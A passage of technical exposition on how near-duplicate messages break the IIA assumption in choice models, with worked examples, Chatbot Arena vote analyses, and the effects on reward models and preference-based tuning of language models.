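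| Choosers | Menu | Dog | Cat | Feline | Odds of dog over cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog lovers | Two words | 88.1% | 11.9% | not on the menu | 7.39 |
| Dog lovers | Three words | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 7.39 |
| Cat lovers | Two words | 11.9% | 88.1% | not on the menu | 0.135 |
| Cat lovers | Three words | 6.3% | 46.8% | 46.8% | 0.135 |
| Everyone | Two words | 50% | 50% | not on the menu | 1 |
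| Everyone | Three words | 42.5% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 1.48 |

Within each group, the odds of "dog" over "cat" are the same on both menus, but across the population they rise from 1 to 1.48. The pair shift is 0.39 and the pooled shift is −0.30, so the pooled data violate IIA even though no individual's choices do.

This happens because "feline" is popular with the same people as "cat". Among dog lovers, it takes about 11% of the choices that would have gone to each of the other words, compared with about 47% among cat lovers. Within each group, the other words all lose the same fraction, as IIA requires. But most people who choose "cat" are cat lovers, and most who choose "dog" are dog lovers, so "cat" loses a larger fraction of its choices overall.

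The more people care about the animal, the closer this comes to full substitution. On the menu of three, "dog" gets 36.6% of the choices if the score advantage is 1 and 48.7% if it is 4. With no advantage, the two groups are identical and "dog" gets a third.

This example contradicts a statement by Xu and colleagues. They describe three kinds of choice model and say that the logit model and what they call soft choice models satisfy IIA, while their dichotomy model doesn't. In a soft choice model, the population contains different types of people, and the probability of choosing message y from menu M is an average over types:

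P(y, M) = average over types z of [exp(r(y|z)) / sum of exp(r(x|z)) for every x in M],

where r(y|z) is the value of message y to a person of type z. For a single type, this is the logit formula, so IIA holds. An average adds up fractions with different denominators, and these generally don't cancel when we divide one choice probability by another. The population in the table is a soft choice model with two types, and it violates IIA.

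The statement also conflicts with Xu and colleagues' treatment of the dichotomy model. As the score advantage grows, the soft choice model's probabilities get arbitrarily close to those of the dichotomy model. If every soft choice model satisfied IIA, the odds of "dog" over "cat" would be the same on both menus however large the advantage, so they couldn't approach 1 on one menu and 2 on the other. The claim is therefore correct only for a single type of person, or for special cases such as types that all have the same differences between scores. This error doesn't weaken their argument about text. If anything, correcting it extends the argument, because IIA can fail for a population even if everyone in it chooses noisily and nobody sees "cat" and "feline" as the same option.

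McFadden and Train (2000) prove in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that, under mild conditions, a mixture of logit choosers can come arbitrarily close to the choice probabilities of any population in which each person picks the option they value most. Their theorem excludes ties, which exact synonyms produce, but increasing the score advantage as above still brings the mixture arbitrarily close to the pet example. They also cite simulations in which fairly few groups captured quite complicated differences in taste.

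So pooled choices that violate IIA usually can't show that any individual does, because a mixture of people who each satisfy IIA can nearly always fit the data. The exception is when a message's share rises after another message joins the menu, which can't happen with a logit chooser or a mixture of them. This ambiguity matters little for the claim about text, because the claim can concern a population as well as an individual.

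### Choosers who click at random

Some people who compare messages for a study or a company don't read them. Suppose that a tenth of choosers click at random, and the rest have fixed tastes, with equal numbers preferring each animal. On the menu of two, "dog" gets half the choices from both kinds of people. On the menu of three, it gets half of the careful 90% and a third of the careless 10%:

0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.483.

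Each word for cat gets 0.258. The pair shift is 0.63, compared with 0.69 for full substitution, and the pooled shift is −0.07.

People who click at random satisfy IIA exactly, because they are equally likely to choose any message on the menu. Each extra wording gives its content another chance of being chosen, just as independent noise does in the logit model. People who always click the top message have the same effect if the order is shuffled. A small fall in the share of "dog" when "feline" is added therefore doesn't show that any dog lover preferred "feline".

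But carelessness can't easily explain a large fall. If a share c of people click at random, the share choosing "dog" falls by c/6, whatever proportion of the others prefer dogs. For it to fall to 42.5%, as it does with the two logit groups, about 45% of people would have to click at random. Nested logit also gives 42.5% if λ is about 0.435. All three explanations imply an even split between "cat" and "feline", so we can't distinguish them using only this menu and the menu of "dog" and "cat".

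The three explanations make different predictions as the number of synonyms grows. With nine equally good words for cat among the options, "dog" gets about 32% with random clicking, 28% in the nested logit model and 23% with the two groups of logit choosers. With unlimited synonyms, its share would fall to zero in the nested logit model and with the two logit groups, but only to about 28% with random clicking, because the careful dog lovers would never switch.

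## What equivalent and near-equivalent messages do to pairwise comparisons

Most preference data come from pairwise comparisons, where there is no third message to draw votes from the other two. These data can still contradict IIA, because IIA constrains how the odds in different pairs relate to each other. Two wordings that people consider exactly equal never cause a violation, but two wordings of slightly different quality can cause a large one.

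### Where the product rule comes from

Take three messages a, b and c, and let P(a), P(b) and P(c) be their choice probabilities, all above zero, when all three are on the menu. Then

[P(a) / P(b)] × [P(b) / P(c)] = P(a) / P(c),

because P(b) cancels. This is arithmetic, so it holds however people choose. IIA adds that each of these ratios equals the odds between the same two messages on a menu of two. Substituting the pairwise odds gives the product rule: the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c equal the odds of a over c.

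Under IIA, the choice shares in two pairs therefore determine the shares in the third pair and in the menu of all three options. *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, by Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, gives an example in which x gets 45% of the choices against z, and y gets 35% against z. Those odds are 9:11 and 7:13, so x must get about 60% against y, and the menu of three must split into 35% for x, 23% for y and 42% for z.

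Under the rule, the log-odds add up to zero around the loop from a to b to c and back to a. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that one score per option can reproduce a set of pairwise odds if and only if this holds for every loop of comparisons. Ten messages form 45 pairs, but their scores have only nine free differences, so the odds must meet 36 independent conditions for the scores to reproduce them.

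If the pairwise odds break the rule, we know that IIA fails without running the three-way choice. The odds within a menu of three always obey the rule, so at least one of them must differ from its pairwise counterpart. If the pairwise odds obey the rule, exactly one split of choices among the three messages would satisfy IIA, and people may or may not produce it.

Pairs can leave the longer menu wide open. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe two populations that rank six language models, a to f. In one, 60% of people rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in exactly the reverse order. The other has ten equal groups with ten different rankings. In both populations, every model beats every later one in the alphabet by 60 to 40. But if people could pick their favourite of all six, f would get 40% of the choices in the first population and none in the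 second. (IIA fails in both, since 1.5 times 1.5 isn't 1.5.)

### Why exact synonyms leave no trace

In the example from Xu and colleagues, "dog", "cat" and "feline" all tie in pairs, so the odds are all 1 and obey the product rule. The rule would also hold if "dog" and "cat" didn't tie. If the odds of "dog" over "cat" are r, the odds of "dog" over an exact synonym of "cat" are also r. The odds between the synonyms are 1, so the rule requires only that r times 1 equals r.

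The equal-score logit model and the two-group model both predict these ties, so pairwise votes on the three words can't distinguish the two models, however many votes are collected. Pairwise data therefore can't test IIA in the case where the argument against it is clearest.

### A clean message and its misspelt copy

Suppose the three messages are "cat", the misspelling "cta" and "dog". When people choose between "cat" and "cta", 95% choose "cat". Each spelling gets half the choices against "dog", because people care much more about the animal than about a typing error. The odds of "cat" over "cta" are 19, and the odds of "cta" over "dog" are 1, so the product rule predicts that "cat" will get 95% against "dog" instead of the 50% it gets.

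No set of scores can fit all three pairs. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores predict that "cat" will get 79% against "cta" and 66% against "dog", and both predictions are wrong. The problem remains without exact ties. If the typing error lowers "cta" to 48% against "dog", the product rule still predicts that "cat" will get almost 95% against "dog".

The nested logit model shows why a small difference in quality matters so much. If "cat" has 19 times the strength of "cta" within their nest, its odds against "dog" are only 19^λ times those of "cta". The table covers the case where "cta" ties with "dog".

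| λ | "Cat" against "cta" | "Cat" against "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary logit) | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 68% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 54% |
| Approaching 0 | 95% | 50% |

Exact synonyms have equal strengths, so the factor is 1^λ, which is 1 for every λ. λ therefore affects pairwise data only when the messages differ in quality.

### Trips, bicycles and rectangles

Economists and psychologists have used examples with this structure since the 1950s. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) traces the structure to Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who in 1958 imagined a consumer torn between two bundles of goods, one of which then improves slightly. In 1965 Luce and Patrick Suppes published a version they credited to the statistician L. J. Savage. In it, a child can't decide between a pony and a bicycle. A second bicycle is, as Davis-Stober and colleagues quote it, "better in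 minor ways, such as having a speedometer". The child would immediately choose the second bicycle over the first but still can't decide between it and the pony.

Tversky's example of trips to Paris and Rome follows the same pattern. Everyone chooses Paris with a bonus of a few dollars over Paris without it, so the product rule implausibly implies that someone torn between the two cities will always choose Paris with the bonus over Rome.

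Experiments have found the same pattern, though less extreme. He and Natenzon describe a 1969 study in which Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had equal areas, and each was chosen about half the time against the other. A third, slightly larger, was chosen 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape and 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. In a 2012 study by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, 21 students chose between lotteries, two of which the experimenters had adjusted until each student was roughly indifferent between them. A third lottery, better than one of the two in every respect, was chosen 95% of the time over that one and 78% of the time over the other. Under the product rule, the two percentages in each study should have been equal.

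As with Debreu's example, replacing the logit formula with another curve wouldn't help, because two options that tie would still need equal scores. The formula in He and Natenzon is more flexible. The probability of choosing one option over another depends on the difference in their values divided by a distance between them. Near-copies are close together, so a small difference in value produces a lopsided vote.

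Shubatt and Yang (2024) argue in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* that comparisons get easier when options share features and when one comes close to being better in every respect. Both conditions hold for a message and its misspelt copy. Their measures of difficulty predicted errors and inconsistency in experiments with pairs of options.

A violation of the product rule doesn't show which pair is anomalous, however. Odds of 19, 1 and 1 could mean that people are unusually decisive about spelling or unusually indecisive about pets. To attribute the violation to similarity, we need to know which options are similar before we look at the votes.

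### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

The largest test of this kind uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models, and vote for the better one or call it a tie. The site's leaderboard gives each model one Bradley–Terry score. Xing found that the log-odds in these votes, summed around loops, differ from zero by more than sampling noise can explain, and attributes this to limited attention. If a large difference between two answers is hard to check, voters may miss it and split almost evenly.

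If near-copies are hard to tell apart, that account suggests that votes between them should be closer to even than the scores imply. The trips example suggests the opposite. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before using any votes, they labelled each pair of models by how closely related they were. They then fitted

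log-odds of i over j = k × (score of i − score of j),

where k is 1 for unrelated models and can take a different value for each kind of relation. A k above 1 means that votes are more lopsided than the scores imply. They dropped ties and kept pairs with at least 50 other votes, which left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs.

| Relation | Example | Pairs | k (95% interval) | k in 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
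| Versions of one model | Two dated releases of GPT-4 | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes in one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

A k of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% into 76%. Results against other models imply that Llama 3 70B should beat Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of votes, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 non-tied votes between them. A simpler check divided the log-odds in direct votes by those implied by shared opponents. The ratios were 1.28, 1.23 and 1.10 for the three relations and 0.99 for unrelated models. The product rule therefore works well on average for unrelated models but fails for related ones.

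The last column comes from a separate set of about 136,000 votes on 53 newer models. Together, its three values differ clearly from 1 (p = 0.004), but the individual values are uncertain because there are so few votes.

In the nested logit model, k is 1/λ, so a k of 1.37 means λ is about 0.73. If the same λ applied to menus of three, adding a second, equally strong version of a model would cut an equally strong rival's share from 50% to about 38%, which is much closer to dilution than to full substitution.

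Bakshi and colleagues also measured how similar the models' answers were, using two sets of votes that include the answers' text. They compared wording by shared vocabulary, with rarer words weighted more, meaning by the similarity of the numerical vectors a language model assigns to the texts, and style by length and formatting, such as headings and bullet points. In the 2025 votes, k rose by 12% for each standard deviation of similarity in wording, and the family labels added almost nothing once wording was accounted for. In the 2024 votes, style predicted k best, and the family labels still added information.

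Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both sets, which counts slightly against an argument about messages that say the same thing. However, two competent answers to one prompt usually have similar meanings, so this measure varies less between pairs and can predict less.

### Other explanations for the lopsided votes

Chatbot Arena often shows new models in the weeks after launch, frequently against their predecessors, so changes in the voters or models over time could distort the comparison. Bakshi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a separate score for each model in each week, and again without each model's first four weeks. For unrelated models that launched within 14 days of each other, k was 0.99.

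| Change to the main analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Weekly scores | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| No votes from launch weeks | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| No debatable family labels | 1.44 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| Only prompts about code | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Same mix of prompts for all pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Ties kept as a separate outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
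| Ties as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

The finding holds under all of these changes, but the options here are models, and a model gives a different message for every prompt. A model's score averages over prompts and voters, and averaging alone can break the product rule. Suppose every vote follows the Bradley–Terry model for its prompt. A new version of a model scores 0.5 above the old one on every prompt, while a rival scores 2 above the old version on half the prompts and 2 below it on the rest. The old version ties with the rival overall, and the new version wins 62% of votes against the old one. Under the product rule, the new version should also win 62% against the rival, but it wins 55%.

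The numbers are the same if the rival appeals to half the voters instead of winning on half the prompts. Bakshi and colleagues let the scores vary across 20 topics and k stayed above 1, but prompts within each broad topic still differ. They say they can't separate the effect of similarity within a single vote from the effect of voters disagreeing about features that related models share. Differences between prompts are the bigger problem for the claim about messages, because they disappear when we compare individual answers to one prompt.

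Bakshi and colleagues also looked for the effect in single messages, using 177,467 human comparisons of summaries from a 2020 project. For two summaries by the same model, k was 1.17, relative to comparisons between a human's summary and a model's. But it was only 1.02 in the part of the data the project had used for training. Among summaries by models, k fell as the texts became more similar, contrary to the Arena result. The researchers call this test inconclusive, so the evidence from Chatbot Arena supports the argument about messages only indirectly.

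### What the correction does to the scores

Allowing for family relations between models barely changes the leaderboard. In the main data, the average model moves by 2.2 Elo points, on a scale where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. No model moves by more than 8 points, and no two related models swap places. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and these votes largely determine the scores.

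The odds between related models change more. On held-out votes, the ordinary scores put their log-odds about 9% too close to even, and the multipliers roughly halved that error. It isn't clear whether the correction carries over to new models. When Bakshi and colleagues applied multipliers from the main data to the 2025 votes, they couldn't distinguish the improvement in predicted odds from zero.

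A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should therefore compare the two directly. In simulations based on the fitted model, 300 direct votes estimated the win rate with an error of about 2.8 percentage points. Ordinary scores based on 3,000 votes against unrelated models had an error of 2.7 points, and more such votes would hardly have reduced it.

### How to treat ties

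People vote for a tie more often when messages are nearly equivalent. In the main Arena data, 44% of votes between versions and 43% of votes between sizes were ties, compared with 35% for unrelated models. This matters because IIA concerns which message people choose, and a tie doesn't show that.

Suppose that 80% of people call "cat" and "cta" a tie, 19% prefer "cat" and 1% prefer "cta". If we drop the ties, "cat" wins 95% of the remaining comparisons. If we count each tie as half a win for each message, "cat" gets 59%. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes half wins as Chatbot Arena's earlier practice. Counting half wins is right if people who call a tie would pick at random when forced to choose, and dropping ties is right if they would split the same way as everyone else.

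Statisticians have two standard ways to keep ties as an outcome of their own. Let d be the difference between two messages' scores.

- **Davidson's model (1970):** the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss are proportional to exp(d/2), ν and exp(−d/2), where ν sets how common ties are. The odds of a win over a loss are exp(d) whatever ν is, so dropping the ties does no harm.
- **Rao and Kupper's model (1967):** people call a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. Dropping the ties then exaggerates the odds, because the votes that remain come from people who perceived a large difference.

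Ameli and colleagues found that both models fitted the ties in Chatbot Arena poorly, with errors above 10%, when a single parameter set how common ties were for all pairs. Bakshi and colleagues used Davidson's model and let the tendency to tie vary by model and by relation.

They didn't fit a threshold model, which could explain part of their result, since related models tie more often. If a share t of votes are ties and the odds are near even, the threshold model implies that dropping ties multiplies the log-odds by 1 + t, while counting them as half wins multiplies the log-odds by 1 − t². Correcting for this with the tie rates above changes k for versions from 1.37 to 1.28 if we drop ties, and from 1.19 to 1.29 if we count them as half wins. For sizes, the corrected values are 1.19 and 1.18, respectively. This calculation is rough, but the two methods then agree closely, and it suggests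 that ties account for about a quarter of the excess in the main result.

A new experiment can avoid the problem by making people choose one message and then asking whether the two seemed equally good. If the experiment must include a tie button, the analysis should report results with ties dropped, with each tie counted as half a win for each message, and with a tie model whose parameter can differ between near-copies and unrelated messages.

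### A pairwise test for messages

To test messages directly, we need three answers to one prompt: an original, a slightly worse paraphrase, and a rival that says something else. People see all three pairs, in random order and with the positions shuffled. The test statistic is

D = log-odds(original over paraphrase) + log-odds(paraphrase over rival) − log-odds(original over rival),

which is zero under IIA. If near-copies are easier to compare, D is positive when the original is the better version. If people overlook the difference between near-copies, as limited attention might lead them to, D is negative.

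The paraphrase has to be noticeably worse than the original, since an exact equivalent would make D zero whether or not IIA holds. The rival should tie with the paraphrase in a pilot study. If IIA holds, the original should then do equally well against both. Random clicking wouldn't change this if it is equally common in every pair, because it would pull both results towards 50% by the same amount. A second set of three unrelated messages would show whether the product rule holds when there are no near-copies.

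The number of choices needed depends mostly on the size of the failure. The figures below assume independent choices, a rival that ties with the paraphrase, and an 80% chance of detecting the failure at the 5% significance level.

| Original against paraphrase | Original against rival | Choices needed per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | about 30 |
| 70% | 50% | about 140 |
| 62% | 59% | about 5,300 |

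The last row has a k of 1.37, similar to that of versions of a model in Chatbot Arena. Detecting an effect of that size would require pooling results from many sets of messages. Seshadri and Ugander show that the minimum number of choices needed for a general test of IIA grows exponentially with the number of options if the test includes every possible menu, but only linearly if it uses pairs alone.

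The same people should judge each pair several times, on different days and with other questions in between, so that they don't just repeat a remembered answer. Suppose D is positive for the group. If half the people always pick the rival over both versions and the other half never do, differences in taste explain the result, and the product rule can't be tested on any one person because the odds are all zero or infinite. If individuals waver between each version and the rival but reliably prefer the original to the paraphrase, IIA fails within a single person's choices.

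## What goes wrong when a model that assumes IIA learns from such choices

A logit model fitted to people's choices among three or more messages can give a higher score to the content that fewer people prefer. Xu and colleagues show this with the two-group model from the pet example, in which each person picks at random among the messages of their favoured type.

### Two messages against one

Suppose 60% of people prefer type 1 messages and 40% prefer type 2. Everyone sees the same menu, which has two type 1 messages and one type 2 message. The majority splits evenly between its two messages, so the choice probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The type 2 message is now the most popular single option. To reproduce these shares, the logit model must give it the higher score:

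score of type 2 − score of type 1 = ln(0.4/0.3) = ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

The model predicts that type 2 will win 57% of direct comparisons with type 1, but type 2 would actually win 40%. The developer sees no sign of this error because the fitted shares match the data exactly, and more annotators would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

When the menu has one message of each type, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and type 1 correctly scores higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The scores are also correct with two messages of each type, because each type's share is then divided in the same way between its messages. So the error comes from unequal numbers of equivalent messages. A menu of two avoids it because it has either one message of each type or two of the same type.

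### How large a majority has to be

In real preference data, the mix of messages varies from menu to menu. Suppose a language model writes each message on a menu of m independently, and a share q of its messages are type 1. Let p be the share of people who prefer type 1. Xu and colleagues derive a general condition for type 1 to get the higher score, which amounts to p being greater than

T = (q − q^m) / (1 − q^m − (1 − q)^m).

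The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Menus with only one type of message tell us nothing about which type people prefer, so only mixed menus matter. The denominator is the probability of a mixed menu.
2. If both types had the same score, the logit model would predict that type 1 gets a share of choices equal to its share of the messages on the menu. T is the average of that share over mixed menus.
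3. People actually choose type 1 from mixed menus with probability p. The best fit therefore raises type 1's score above type 2's if p is greater than T, and lowers it if p is less than T.

The table shows what happens when 80% of the messages are type 1. The last two columns give the best-fitting scores for a population in which 60% prefer type 1.

| Messages on the menu | Majority needed (T) | Type 1 score minus type 2 score | Predicted share for type 1 in a pair |
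|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | +0.41 | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 66% | −0.30 | 43% |
| 5 | 70% | −0.50 | 38% |

If 60% of people prefer type 1, the fitted model scores type 1 higher when it learns from pairs, scores both types equally with menus of three, and scores type 2 higher with menus of four. As menus get longer, the majority needed for type 1 to score higher approaches 80%, the share of type 1 among the messages. The majority needed is 50% for pairs, whatever the language model writes, and for menus of any length if the language model writes both types equally often.

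Xu and colleagues found the same reversal when they simulated choices from the two-group model. Training on pairs favours the majority's type, but training on longer menus can favour the minority's. Since the simulations assume the two-group model, they only confirm the calculation.

The error always works against whichever type of message the language model writes most often. If only 20% of messages were type 1, a menu of four would give type 1 the higher score even if just 34% of people preferred it. This limits the damage if developers tune the language model in small steps and collect new menus after each one, because as type 1 becomes less common, it needs less support to get the higher score. With menus of four and 60% support, the process would settle at about 68% type 1 messages. With very long menus it would settle at 60%, the same as type 1's support in the population. The reversal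 is therefore most harmful when a developer collects data once and then tunes the model heavily.

### From scores to what the chatbot writes

A wrong score changes the chatbot more when the tuning is stronger. Developers usually tune a language model to maximize its average score minus a penalty for departing from its original output. In the standard version, the penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probability distribution is from the original. The optimal probabilities are found by multiplying each message's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescaling so that they add up to 1.

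Suppose the language model starts with 80% type 1 messages, as in the table. The share of type 1 after tuning is then:

| Training data | β = 1 (light tuning) | β = 0.1 (heavy tuning) |
|---|---|---|
| Menus of two | 86% | 99.6% |
| Menus of four | 75% | 17% |

Light tuning on menus of four barely changes the output, but heavy tuning makes the chatbot write mostly what the minority wants, even though the two scores differ by only 0.3.

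### One answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4

Xu and colleagues also tested the reversal on real text, with a single prompt about Oppenheimer. Two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4, wrote the answers. Each menu had one answer from GPT-3.5 and either one or three from GPT-4, depending on the condition. GPT-4 was also the annotator, and it favoured its own answers about 70% of the time.

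The reward model was about 70% accurate on test data after training on 800 menus of two. Its accuracy was below 50%, which is worse than guessing, after training on menus of four.

A reward model that distinguishes answers only by which model wrote them can be expected to reach at most about 70% accuracy. If each test pair has one answer from each model, always scoring the GPT-4 answer higher agrees with the annotator 70% of the time, and always scoring the GPT-3.5 answer higher agrees 30% of the time. Accuracy below 50% therefore suggests that the reward model usually scored the GPT-3.5 answer higher, although the annotator usually preferred the GPT-4 answer.

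On a menu of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30% of the choices and the GPT-4 answers average about 23.3% each. The odds of the GPT-3.5 answer over an average GPT-4 answer are then 9 to 7, so under the logit formula, which assumes IIA, it should win about 56% of pairs. It actually wins about 30%. For IIA to hold with GPT-4's answers winning 70% of pairs, the three GPT-4 answers would together need to take 87.5% of the choices from the menu.

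The arithmetic at the end of the paper's account of this experiment is wrong because it confuses two cases. Under IIA, an answer that gets 2/5 of the choices against one rival would get 2/11 against three rivals as good as that one. The figure of 2/3 applies when an answer gets 2/5 against three equal rivals and is then compared with just one of them. The mistake doesn't affect the experiment's results.

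No human took part in the experiment, so it shows what happens to a reward model when choices violate IIA, but it doesn't show that people's choices violate it. It also used only one prompt, which makes the task unusually simple. The reward model has to do little more than tell GPT-4's style from GPT-3.5's, so the experiment is close to the calculation with two types. With thousands of prompts, the same kind of content wouldn't always have more copies on the menu, and some of the errors might cancel out.

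### How much substitution the reversal needs

The two-group model assumes full substitution. With partial substitution, the fitted scores still shrink the majority's lead but may not reverse it.

We can see this with the nested logit model, in which λ = 1 means dilution and λ near 0 means full substitution. Suppose again that type 1 wins 60% of pairs, for odds of 1.5, and that the menu has two type 1 messages and one type 2. The odds of each type 1 message over the type 2 message are then 1.5 × 2^(λ−1). The scores reverse only if these odds fall below 1, which requires λ below about 0.41. For the menus of four in the Oppenheimer experiment, where GPT-4's answers win 70% of pairs, reversal requires λ below about 0.23.

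The votes between versions of one model in Chatbot Arena imply a λ of about 0.73. At that value, the odds in the first example fall from 1.5 to 1.24, so the majority's type still scores higher. But a 52% majority's type would score lower, because its odds start at only 1.08. Bakshi and colleagues caution that their result may not carry over to reward models, which score single answers. The large reversals become plausible if people substitute between paraphrases much more than these votes imply; otherwise, reversals will mainly affect small majorities.

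### A method that fails even on pairs

Xu and colleagues argue that some training methods go wrong even when every menu has only two messages. Their example is inclusive learning, which has no separate reward model and instead uses the language model's own output probabilities as the strengths in the logit formula. If π(x) is the probability that the language model writes message x, the method assumes that people choose x from a menu with probability π(x) divided by the sum of π over the menu. Training adjusts π to fit the recorded choices.

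Suppose that 60% of people prefer type 1, and that there are ten possible type 1 messages and n possible type 2 messages. Every type 1 message beats every type 2 message by 60 to 40, and messages of the same type tie. To fit these pairs, the language model must write each type 1 message 1.5 times as often as each type 2 message. The ten type 1 messages then have a combined weight of 15 and the type 2 messages a combined weight of n, so the probability that the output is type 1 is

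15 / (15 + n).

| Type 2 messages (n) | Output that is type 1 | People who prefer type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 60% |
| 15 | 50% | 60% |
| 45 | 25% | 60% |
| 135 | 10% | 60% |

People's preferences are the same in every row. The type 2 messages take over the output only because there are more ways to write them.

The odds are 1.5 between the types and 1 within them, so they satisfy the product rule and the logit model fits every pair perfectly. The error comes from assuming, as IIA implies, that these odds also hold when the menu is everything the language model could write. If the two-group population chose from that whole menu, 60% would still pick a type 1 message, however many type 2 messages there were.

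A long explanation can be worded in far more ways than a short, direct answer. A language model that assigned roughly equal probability to every wording of both answers would almost never give the short one, even if most people preferred it.

The usual procedure with a reward model can have the same problem. If the language model starts out equally likely to write every message and β is 1, multiplying each probability by exp(score) gives type 1 a share of exactly 15/(15 + n). Two things normally limit the problem. Stronger tuning (a lower β) gives the difference in scores more weight, so at β = 0.1 and n = 135, type 1 makes up 81% of the output instead of 10%. Also, a language model trained on ordinary text doesn't start out equally likely to write every wording. If all the long explanations together start with 20% of the probability, splitting that 20% among more wordings doesn't change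 their combined share of the output.

### When near-copies distort ordinary pairwise scores

So far, a reward model trained on pairs has learned the right scores because the two-group population's pairwise choices obey the product rule. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) considers annotators with more varied tastes, each following their own Bradley–Terry model. A developer fits a single set of scores to everyone's choices. The paper proves that adding a near-copy of one message can then change the fitted scores substantially, no matter how close the copy is.

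The fitted scores depend on average win rates. When every pair of messages is compared equally often, the scores rank messages by their average win rate against all the others, an earlier result that Procaccia and colleagues build on. Adding a near-copy of a message makes that message count twice in every other message's average.

For a simple example, suppose that people compare answers recommending soup, chicken and pizza. Each person has a fixed ranking:

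- 40% rank them soup, chicken, pizza.
- 30% rank them chicken, pizza, soup.
- 30% rank them pizza, soup, chicken.

Soup beats chicken and chicken beats pizza, both by 70 to 30, but pizza beats soup by 60 to 40. We then add a second pizza answer that people like exactly as much as the first.

| Answer | Average win rate with one pizza answer | Average win rate with two |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 55% | 50% |
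| Chicken | 50% | 57% |
| Pizza (each) | 45% | 47% |

Soup has the highest score at first, but chicken overtakes it when we add a second pizza answer, even though nobody has changed their mind about soup or chicken. This happens because chicken does well against pizza and is now compared with it twice. It can't happen in the two-group population, because one set of scores already fits every pair exactly and still does after we add a duplicate.

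Procaccia and colleagues also ran a case study with the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. The researchers trained one reward model on the original comparisons and another on a dataset with near-copies added. The first model gave descriptions about romance the highest average score, while the second gave descriptions about art the highest. Like the Oppenheimer experiment, the study used one prompt and no human annotators. The researchers present it as a single instance of the problem and draw no conclusion about how common it is.

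Collecting only pairs therefore avoids the reversal in the two-group model, but duplicates can still distort the scores. The size of the distortion depends on how people disagree and on which messages have copies.

### Splitting longer menus into pairs

Longer menus are attractive because an annotator who reads four answers can tell the developer more than an annotator who reads two. Xu and colleagues suggest keeping longer menus but splitting each one into pairs before fitting the model. Whether this works depends on what the annotators reported.

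If they only picked a favourite, the obvious way to split the menu into pairs is to record that the favourite beat each of the other messages. Suppose ten people see two type 1 messages and one type 2. Six pick a type 1 message, and each of their choices gives one win over the type 2 message and one over the other type 1 message. Four pick the type 2 message, and each of their choices gives two wins over type 1. The data then contain six wins for type 1 over type 2 and eight for type 2 over type 1. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these pairs puts type 2 ahead by ln(8/6), which is ln(4/3) again. When menus vary in their mix of messages, type 1 also needs the same majority as before splitting.

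Pairing each winner with just one randomly chosen loser from its menu doesn't help either. When a type 1 message wins, the loser is a type 2 message only half the time, whereas the loser is always type 1 when the type 2 message wins. Comparisons between the two types therefore give three wins for type 1 to every four for type 2, the same ratio as before.

Splitting does work if people rank the whole menu. The six people who prefer type 1 put both type 1 messages above the type 2 message, which gives 12 wins for type 1. The other four put the type 2 message above both, which gives 8 wins for type 2. The ratio is 60 to 40, the same as if people had compared the messages in pairs. This holds for any mix of messages, because everyone who sees the same menu contributes the same number of comparisons between the types.

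The developer has to split the rankings, though. When fitted to the same ten people's rankings, the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of logit choices, puts type 1 ahead by ln 2. This implies that type 1 would win 67% of pairs instead of 60%. The error now favours the majority, because a person who ranks one type 1 message first also ranks the other second, and the model counts this as further evidence that type 1 is better.

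The remedy requires full rankings, which take annotators more time, or direct comparisons of pairs. If annotators only pick a favourite, no way of splitting the menu can recover the missing information. Shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 could come from the two-group population, in which type 2 wins 40% of pairs, or from a population that follows the logit model, in which it wins 57%. To tell them apart, the developer needs some pairwise choices or a reason to believe that two of the messages are alike, which could justify giving each of them less weight.

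Splitting choices from longer menus into pairs also discards information. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons are not enough to identify how people's tastes for different messages are correlated, but that choices of the best of three are. Those correlations distinguish two wordings of one answer from two unrelated answers. A developer who wants to replace the logit model with one that allows for similarity should therefore keep the longer-menu choices intact and also collect some pairs.

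## Whether counting equivalent messages as one restores IIA

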